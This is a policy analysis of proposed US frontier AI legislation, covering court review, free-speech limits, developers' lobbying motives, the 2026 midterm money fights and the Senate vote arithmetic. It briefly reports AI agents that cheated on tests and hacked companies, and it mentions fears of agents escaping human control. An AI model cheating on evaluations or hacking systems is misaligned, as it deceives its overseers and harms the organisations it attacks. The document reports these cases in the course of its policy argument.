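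On factual questions, however, judges remain reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions. In a 1983 nuclear power case, the Supreme Court told them to be at their most deferential when an agency works at the frontiers of science. That deference matters a great deal for evidence like METR's. The FRONTIER Act's lenient standard of review would let a court uphold an order based on a careful but uncertain assessment. The same assessment might well have failed under Anthropic's October draft, which ruled out deference.

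The government may also act first and hold a hearing later if the danger is urgent enough. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because officials had to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary up to 30 days after a developer asks for a hearing, which a court might find too slow for a company losing millions of dollars a day.

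Binding rules also take time. Khan points out that an agency cannot revise them at will, because federal law requires it to publish a proposal, consider comments and justify each change. OpenAI wants institutions that keep adapting to new models. An agency could adapt its test questions quickly, but changing a legal threshold could take a year or more, and the change could then be challenged in court.

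### Would free speech protect a model?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Federal appeals judges in California relied on it in 2024 to block parts of two state laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that a duty to publish its opinion on catastrophic risk is similar to these requirements.

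The comparison is imperfect because both California laws concerned companies' judgments about other people's speech, while a frontier report concerns what a product can do, such as help someone make a weapon. Courts usually allow the government to require factual warnings about products. Requirements to report facts, such as test results and incident dates, are the most likely to survive a court challenge, especially if the developer sends them confidentially to a regulator. Anthropic's proposal that evaluators publish their disagreements also reduces the legal risk, because the developer then doesn't have to voice an opinion it rejects.

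Stopping publication raises a harder legal question because the government faces a heavy burden when it tries to prevent speech in advance. In 1971 it failed to keep newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. But in 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the order.

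Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require export licenses for publishing encryption source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The argument is weaker for model weights, because they are numbers that nobody can read to learn the developer's ideas. A developer that publishes its weights would still have a better argument than a company that only sells access to a model on its own servers.

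The FRONTIER Act gives developers an extra reason to make such constitutional arguments, because courts could hear only constitutional objections before the secretary's order became final. A company that thought the secretary had misread the evidence would have to present its complaint as a constitutional one or wait until the order was final.

### Can a court move as fast as a release?

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency justifies it. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends, requires more evidence and usually takes weeks. Anthropic's case against the Department of War moved fast for a lawsuit of its size. The dispute came to a head in February 2026, and the judge granted the company a preliminary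 injunction on 26 March, then paused it for seven days, according to thezvi's *AI #162*.

A few weeks' delay in issuing an order would be dangerous for a model on a company's servers, but the company could still switch the model off. Once a developer posts a model's weights openly, people around the world can copy them within hours, so even an order that arrives the next morning would achieve almost nothing.

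Most of this problem comes from late notice rather than slow judges. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its risk assessment as late as the day of release. If the developer had to send the assessment to the government 30 days earlier, even the process in Anthropic's October draft would often be quick enough. Advance notice would help less with internal deployment, because a developer can start using a model as soon as it is trained, or earlier.

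### Wait for the capacity, or legislate to create it?

The best argument for waiting is that a weak test can be worse than none. If the government certifies models using methods that METR doubts would reveal a serious danger, customers and officials may be less cautious than they should be. A badly supported order might also lose in court and leave a precedent that hampers the next one. On this view, Congress should fund CAISI and the science of evaluation now and impose binding tests once evaluators know what the results mean.

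But the capacity may never develop without the law. Few investors will fund an evaluation company while no developer has to hire one. Skilled people have little reason to join an agency whose advice everyone may ignore. Evaluators learn by working with frontier models, and developers can now refuse or withdraw that access. ARI also argues that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. If that is right, delaying the law leaves the public dependent on promises that developers may not keep.

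Legislating before the science is settled is the stronger position for most of the duties, because they don't all need the same science. Khan considers public reporting the most ready part of OpenAI's plan, since companies and states have already produced templates. Incident reports, compulsory access for evaluators and a stable budget for CAISI don't depend on a reliable test for misalignment either. A power to stop a model could begin with cases that evaluators can prove today, such as a model that gives working help with a biological weapon.

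Waiting makes more sense for requirements that depend on measurements nobody can make yet, such as a ban on training models above a set level of danger. Congress could authorize such a ban now, to take effect only after the agency has published a test and outside scientists have reviewed it. The agency would need a deadline, because the companies it regulates would have a strong incentive to keep finding fault with the test.

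## Why would companies ask for stricter rules than Washington has passed?

The developers' conduct best fits a wish for rules that bind their rivals as well as themselves. Anthropic also seems reluctant to let officials decide when to stop one of its models. Companies with these motives may fear the technology too. Motives matter to Congress mainly because they help predict whether a company will still support a strict bill once it has a chance of passing.

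### What each motive predicts

| Explanation | Conduct it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere concern | The company accepts costly limits before the law requires them and asks for the same rules in private as in public |
| A wish to bind rivals equally | It takes small steps alone and wants a law for the expensive ones |
| Protection from new entrants | It favors low thresholds and costly licensing |
| Escape from tougher state laws | It backs federal bills only if they override the states |
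| Reputation before a stock listing | Its boldest proposals come before the listing, and its sacrifices are cheap |
| Low-cost support for rules unlikely to pass | It praises strict rules in essays and resists them in live bills |

Endorsing a mild law fits nearly all of these explanations. The more useful evidence comes from cases where a company had something to lose.

### Endorsements and private requests

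Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53. It also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to an investigation by San Francisco Public Press (2026). Late amendments weakened the bill. For example, one required companies to report the theft of model weights only if it caused death or injury. California's legislature refused to release its correspondence, so outsiders can't tell which company asked for which change.

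In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315, while a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the state House passed the bill unanimously. The two companies were therefore supporting a bill that had a chance of becoming law. But Transformer also infers from their endorsements that they didn't expect compliance to be onerous, so the endorsements are weak evidence that the companies are willing to make sacrifices.

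OpenAI's record is less consistent. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned to weaken New York's RAISE Act in 2025. The following June, OpenAI called that law part of the starting point for national rules. San Francisco Public Press names Brockman, not OpenAI, as the donor, but legislators would have found the connection hard to ignore.

Anthropic's October draft is the best evidence of what a developer wanted in private, and it was weaker than the company's public framework. This suggests that sincere concern is not the whole explanation. The draft would also have overridden state rules, which is consistent with wanting to escape them. But Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED (2026) that the company was separately urging states to pass tougher laws than those of 2025. A company that mainly wanted to avoid state regulation would have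 had little reason to do that.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, suggested that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it. This motive explains the draft better than any in the table, because Anthropic had been through the June shutdown and its draft would make the Commerce Department go through a judge to order another. It would also explain the company's reported objection to a standing injunction power in the Senate bill.

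Amodei's November principles would give officials much more discretion, so either Anthropic has changed its mind or its lobbying still differs from the principles. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock predicted Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills in practice, though he said he would love to be wrong. Nobody had yet turned the five principles into a bill that Anthropic could support or oppose.

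Lobbying totals don't show whether a company lobbied for stricter rules, because disclosures list subjects such as safety standards and export controls but not which side the company took. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter alone.

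### Rules adopted unasked

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if that meant pausing while its competitors continued. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. Critics see this as proof that the company's concern was never serious, but a company might also do this if it thought that pausing alone would hurt it badly and make nobody safer.

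Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and waits 75 days before letting each new model help build the next. If the rival doesn't wait, the first delay uses up most of the lead and the second eliminates it. If a law makes both companies wait, the developer can show the same restraint and keep a lead of about 90 days.

The wait that Anthropic now imposes on itself closely fits this reasoning. It lasts 14 days, much less than the wait Amodei wants in law, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

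Delaying the training run was probably a bigger sacrifice. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He considers the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

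Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can verify the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock prospectus on 26 October, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since misleading investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic disclosed the delay before the November principles, so it was not a new sacrifice made to support them.

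The stock listing explains less of Amodei's position than its timing suggests. He published his most demanding proposals 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but he had already asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023. The listing did expose a conflict between his proposals and shareholders' interests. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's prospectus described each Claude model helping to build the next as a "virtuous cycle" that could give it a competitive advantage. Amodei wants Congress to slow that process, but until it does, Anthropic's shareholders benefit from the process continuing.

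Many people inside the companies do seem worried. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories of July's appeal for government help in slowing AI. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, which is easier to sign than a request to slow down now. Their employers could also lobby cautiously despite this concern.

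### The case that the rules would protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that by August 2026 he was calling the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses.

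Stricter rules could favor large, established developers because compliance has fixed costs. If evaluations, lawyers and security cost every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 4 percent for one earning $500 million. Waiting for tests would also hurt a company with one product more than a company with several. Established developers would help design the tests, and they have close ties to many of the people qualified to run them. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that incumbents would write the rules and then keep newcomers out.

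Sacks added in September that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability already gave them enough reason to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has also chosen liability, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December. But liability deters catastrophes less well, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

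Amodei denies trying to burden small companies, writing that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies" (quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Sacks replied that Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the computing power used for today's leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

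He is right about the compute, but the June framework's revenue and spending tests would exempt a start-up that trained a model above the threshold and earned $50 million, unless it spent very large sums on research. According to InfoCom, Sacks also warned that the lower threshold could affect much of Silicon Valley. That is unlikely for now, since Epoch AI estimates that about 18 models exceeded 10^25 FLOPs in May.

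Formal exemptions may not fully protect small companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute the idea that revenue thresholds spare them. Customers could still impose similar requirements on them. Baker Botts already advises companies that buy AI to ask their suppliers about safety testing and incident reporting, and expects these subjects to shape future contracts. A hospital used to seeing an outside audit from Anthropic might want one from a start-up too.

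Developers of open-weight models have a more basic problem: they can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so they couldn't obey an order to reverse its release. The under secretary could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so some of these developers' worry that a regulator might lower them to cover their models is misplaced. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that the act would in practice leave most open models alone, and that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, however dangerous, and prevent catastrophes. That conflict is real for the few open models that reach the frontier, and exempting them would expose the public to models that nobody can recall.

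Anthropic's proposals only partly fit the theory that AI companies seek regulation as a barrier to entry. A company that wanted to price out challengers would have favored expensive government licensing of evaluators, but the October draft let evaluators certify themselves. Amodei's waiting period would also restrict the leading company and give slower ones time to catch up. The capture argument is stronger against licensing and mandatory audits, and strongest against private agreements among leading companies on the pace of development.

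### The complaint that the proposals ask too little

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, undercutting its own safety pledges and having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). More than 1,000 people eventually signed it.

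The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, but also Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of developing AI faster. They could all think Anthropic's reputation was undeserved and still disagree about what Congress should do, so the statement is better evidence of distrust of the company than of support for stricter law.

The Center for AI Safety's own reasons do point towards stricter law. Its *AISN #86* argues that Anthropic has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company. It also says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its only funders, which makes researchers afraid to criticize them. Sacks makes a similar complaint about evaluators, but he wants to keep such people from policing the industry, whereas the Center fears that they will be too gentle with Anthropic. A thousand signatures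 suggest that the fear of speaking out is far from universal.

Supporters of a ban think that slowing down would not be enough. The bill from Sanders and Casar would outlaw superintelligence permanently and would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, calls for a conditional ban instead, to last until there is both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

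Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can make it safe. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do. So thezvi wants him to say whether he would accept a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his disagreement with the ban's supporters is about how dangerous AI is, and a treaty with China would not resolve it.

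### Do ambitious proposals move Congress?

A demand that goes well beyond what Congress will accept can make a moderate bill look reasonable. It can also frighten potential supporters and give opponents an easy target. In June, Axios predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Those accusations came, but Sacks had been making them since the previous year.

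Other developers moved closer to Anthropic's position. Altman and Hassabis both published plans for outside testing that summer, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is poor evidence that his opposition hardened, because he had resisted strict rules before Amodei asked for them and he signed the accord on outside auditors later that month.

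Congress also became more willing to consider a power to stop models. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act added one about six weeks after Amodei's essay. The July break-ins may explain part of this change, but they can't explain all of it, because the AI Kill Switch Act was written before OpenAI disclosed them. Amodei's proposal and the government's improvised shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June may also have contributed.

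After the summer, the incidents probably mattered more than anything the companies wrote. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cited agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies, and called this a warning shot.

Anthropic's October draft took the opposite approach and asked for less than the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, already contained. Opponents of regulation could have cited the draft as evidence that even the most safety-minded developer thought the bill went too far. But safety advocates attacked the draft, and within days Anthropic promised to reconsider even its risk thresholds. In late November, Amodei followed Trahan in wanting to protect stricter state laws. By then, members of Congress and outside critics were pushing Anthropic towards stricter rules at least as much as Anthropic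 was pushing them.

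## What could pass under the Congress elected in November 2026?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, so they will decide which AI bills get a vote. Most of those bills will still need votes from at least four Republican senators and President Trump's signature. A bill to give CAISI more money could probably get both, and one to require incident reporting has a reasonable chance. A legal limit on how fast companies use AI to build better AI would almost certainly fail.

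### What voters say they want

Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI will harm society more than it will help, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An answer that broad could reflect worries about jobs, electricity bills, chatbots or a catastrophe.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys, of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Among employed people, 41 percent were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The share was 50 percent among Democrats, 41 percent among independents and 32 percent among Republicans. More people opposed new data centers in their area (49 percent) than favored them (21 percent). A senator could not learn from these results whether voters want developers to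 hire auditors.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,690 adults surveyed in July supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before deployment, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a safety rule in a survey, so these figures probably overstate how many people would still want the rule if it delayed a product they liked.

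Two other surveys gave respondents a harder choice. In one, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). However, an advocacy group that writes the alternatives can influence the result.

University of Maryland researchers presented survey respondents with arguments against regulation, and a majority found convincing the argument that mandatory disclosure would be government overreach. Still, 74 percent favored requiring companies to tell the government, if asked, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. Support was nearly the same among Republicans (77 percent) and Democrats (76 percent), which is useful to a sponsor looking for Republican votes, although the question wasn't about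 frontier models.

Voters think much less of rules that companies write. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Public advocacy by Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore do little to help a bill's sponsors, even when the companies propose the rules that most people want.

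### How much AI mattered on election day

More than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. Because the question combined the two subjects, the figure does not distinguish voters angry about a local construction project from those who fear that AI agents will escape human control. Much of the campaign was about data centers. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning them, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Big majorities of voters opposed building one in their community, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports.

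*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the economy still mattered most to voters. Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the result largely to the war with Iran and the rising cost of living. The election is therefore weak evidence that voters would punish a senator for opposing mandatory audits.

It is better evidence that looking close to the AI industry has become risky. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, who said the party's promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Trump also cites beating China as a reason to avoid strict AI rules. That argument may still be right, but Republicans have less reason to think it wins votes.

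### What $117 million bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Each network had a separate arm for each party.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Notable donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, $25 million | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit and barred it from using the money on elections |
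| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The networks' totals add up to at least $117 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million, but only for House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

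Leading the Future's success rate of 85 percent, against 59 percent for Public First, is weak evidence of its influence, because the network backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The two networks competed most directly in a June Democratic primary in New York. They spent $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their total primary spending, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First, which supported him, spent about $15 million to Leading the Future's $8 million. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat removed an opponent of Leading the Future without clearly giving it an ally.

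Its most expensive effort in a competitive general election race also failed. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stricter rules, spent more than $1 million against two House candidates, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It is hard to know how much difference any of this money made, because so many Republicans lost that year.

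Some winners also disagree with their backers. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom the group supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both have good reason to defend state laws in the new House.

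Industry money may still be more effective at stopping a bill than at choosing a Congress. Supporters need a House majority, 60 senators and the president, while opponents need to block only one of these. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, Stan reports, and says it will spend again in 2028. But Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members would fear voters on this issue much more than "pro-AI spending", according to NDTV Profit.

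### Counting the votes

Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate, taking nine seats from Republicans. In the House they won at least 259 of 435 seats. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), published when they had 258, describes the result as their best in a general election in decades. Three House seats were still undecided at the start of December. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) lists a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December.

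| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

This assumes that every Democrat votes in favor, and each defection raises the number of Republicans needed by one. The 56 senators include independents who sit with the party, such as Bernie Sanders. If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, they would need 28 Republicans instead of 31 to override a veto in the House.

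Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, emphasized after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Whether a bill becomes law also depends heavily on Trump. If he supports it, Democrats should find the four Republican senators they need fairly easily. A bill with only those four becomes law if he signs it or leaves it unsigned for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session. If he vetoes it, Democrats need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override him.

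Abolishing the Senate's 60-vote rule would help less than it seems, because the president could still veto bills. Democrats could abolish the rule with a simple majority, but Senate leader Chuck Schumer sidestepped a question about it the day after the election, according to Murray and Miranda, in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*.

Democrats could fund CAISI through a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But the rules for such bills exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and they would probably exclude a duty to hire an auditor. Trump could veto the budget bill too.

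### What would Trump sign?

Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, The Rio Times reports. His tone then varied. The day after the vote, he expected to get along with Democrats unless they were "destructive", but reminded reporters that "I have the power of the veto", according to Reuters. On 20 November he said he might work with them on health care. Two days later he wrote that working with Schumer would be "very hard". Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on 1 December.

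Trump's unpopularity could make it easier for some Republicans to defy him. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,521 adults in mid-November put his approval at 32 percent, with a margin of error of about three points. But Republican senators also have to win primaries, and approval among all adults is weak evidence of how Republican primary voters would react to a senator who defied him.

The president prefers voluntary measures on AI and wants to override state AI laws. He might still accept a bill based on the September accord, under which the companies already hire outside auditors. He would find it awkward to call those audits an intolerable burden a year after praising them. He could more easily reject mandatory licensing, which his June order ruled out.

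President Trump's support for an emergency power to stop a model is harder to predict. His commerce secretary would exercise it until January 2029, which might appeal to him. But the FRONTIER Act would also require the secretary to give reasons and evidence, and the administration publicly gave neither when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

### Who would write the bill?

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats will chair the committees that receive them. The change in chairs could help S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill, which has stalled in Ted Cruz's committee.

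Democrats have not agreed on which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, their nominee for House speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

Senators have competing plans. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee to coordinate work now spread across several panels. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint panel with the House that would develop broader proposals while the existing committees continue with near-term bills (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen in the race for leader, has not taken a public position on the idea.

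As many as eight House committees could have claimed part of the June draft. A special panel could prevent this problem, but it would help less if Congress let it only study and recommend, because the existing committees could then hold up its proposals. Setting up the panel could also take months.

Democrats also disagree about what AI legislation should do. Trahan and Jacobs want audits, incident reports and an emergency power. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to ban superintelligence. Other Democrats, such as Jimmy Panetta of California, stress innovation and competitiveness. Leading the Future supported Panetta with nearly $600,000.

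With 259 seats, Democrats can lose 41 of their own members and still pass a bill without Republicans. If every Republican opposed the bill, 42 Democrats could block it. Supporters of a ban might vote for audits as a first step, or they might refuse to endorse a system that lets companies keep building more powerful models. A bill moderate enough for Trump to sign would make that choice harder.

The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus gives members of both parties a place to negotiate before they commit. It also plans to look into AI incidents through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. But it can't send a bill to the floor, and it is too small to supply the 31 Republicans needed to override a veto.

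From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies' documents and question their executives without passing a law, and so without 60 Senate votes or Trump's consent. They have already signaled interest in how AI companies disclose safety incidents, Lau and colleagues report. A subpoena might uncover details of the July break-ins that developers have kept private, but it could not create a lasting duty to report future ones.

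### A separate bill, a package or the defense bill

A separate bill on frontier AI would be the easiest to understand but also to block, because its opponents could vote against it without giving up anything else they wanted. Democratic leaders would have to find Senate floor time for it, and it would offer little to Republicans who didn't already care about frontier safety.

A package can attract more votes by giving different members different things. Congress did this with a bill on permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it 63–32 on 19 November 2026, with 14 Democrats in favor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The House passed it 249–176 on 1 December and sent it to Trump. The nearly 500-page bill also regulates part of the AI industry. It would make data center developers pay for power lines and other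 grid upgrades and require data centers to report their energy use, according to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*.

That package had advantages that frontier safety lacks. The leaders of two Senate committees, from both parties, negotiated it over the whole two-year Congress, and the White House strongly supported it. Obernolte's plan to recombine the AI bills in December had neither an agreed text on frontier safety nor White House support for its strictest duties. A package in 2027 or 2028 could combine frontier safety with child protection or worker training, but it would probably take about as long to negotiate.

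The remaining route is to attach an AI provision to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. The usual choice is the annual defense bill, and the fiscal 2027 version includes a pay raise for service members. A president who wanted to block one provision would have to veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

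Three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China were close to passing this way after Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include them in the final defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed to include them, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Negotiators expected to release the text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

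- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, instead of permanently as in the November version. It still aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, could service restricted machines with US permission instead of facing an outright ban.

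A year earlier, the same route had failed for the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it, and the White House helped get it removed from the defense bill. Chip restrictions had much better prospects in 2026. A House committee had approved an earlier version of the Overwatch bill 42 to 2 in January, and leaders of both parties supported chip restrictions. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and in November his Commerce Department restricted some of the same remote access. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also damaged the company's standing in Congress.

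Few of these conditions apply to frontier safety rules. The FRONTIER Act had not received a committee vote, its original sponsors disagreed about state law, and Trump had not endorsed mandatory duties on developers. Leaders had tried and failed to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill a year earlier, which shows that attaching a provision to a popular bill isn't enough to pass it when one party strongly opposes it.

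Some safety measures would still fit a defense bill. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA review models, and S. 2938 uses the Energy Department, which maintains nuclear weapons. Congress could also require AI companies with military contracts to protect their model weights. Audits of every large developer are harder to present as defense policy. After December 2026, the next chance would be the fiscal 2028 bill, which Congress would normally finish in late 2027.

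### Which provisions could get through?

The ratings below are judgments based on members' public positions and the bills they sponsor. They assume the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule.

| Provision | Democrats united | Enough Republican senators | Trump's signature | Likely to clear | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money for CAISI | Likely | Likely | Likely | 3 of 3 | Spending bill |
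| Incident reports and published safety plans | Likely | Likely | Unclear | 2 of 3 | Package |
| Yearly outside audits | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | 1 of 3 | Package |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | 1 of 3 | Package |
| Mandatory federal testing before release | Likely | Unclear | Unlikely | 1 of 3 | Defense bill |
| A federal floor that protects all stricter state laws | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | 1 of 3 | Separate bill |
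| Broad preemption of state AI laws | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | 2 of 3 | None |
| Waiting period before a model helps improve others | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely | 0 of 3 | None |
| Ban on superintelligence | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | 0 of 3 | None |

Failing at one gate is usually enough to defeat a bill, so counting how many gates it would pass can mislead. Broad preemption has the support of Trump and most Republicans, but in the new Senate it would also need the votes of 16 Democrats, and Democratic leaders would have to let it come to a vote. It is therefore less likely to pass than yearly audits, which have fewer firm Republican supporters but would not clearly fail at any gate.

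CAISI funding is the easiest provision to pass because it imposes no requirements on companies, and the administration has already asked for an increase. Incident reporting is harder, but Moran sponsors it in the House, and OpenAI and Anthropic both support some version of it. The White House opposed Utah's bill on reporting and safety plans, though it might accept a federal version as part of a deal on state law.

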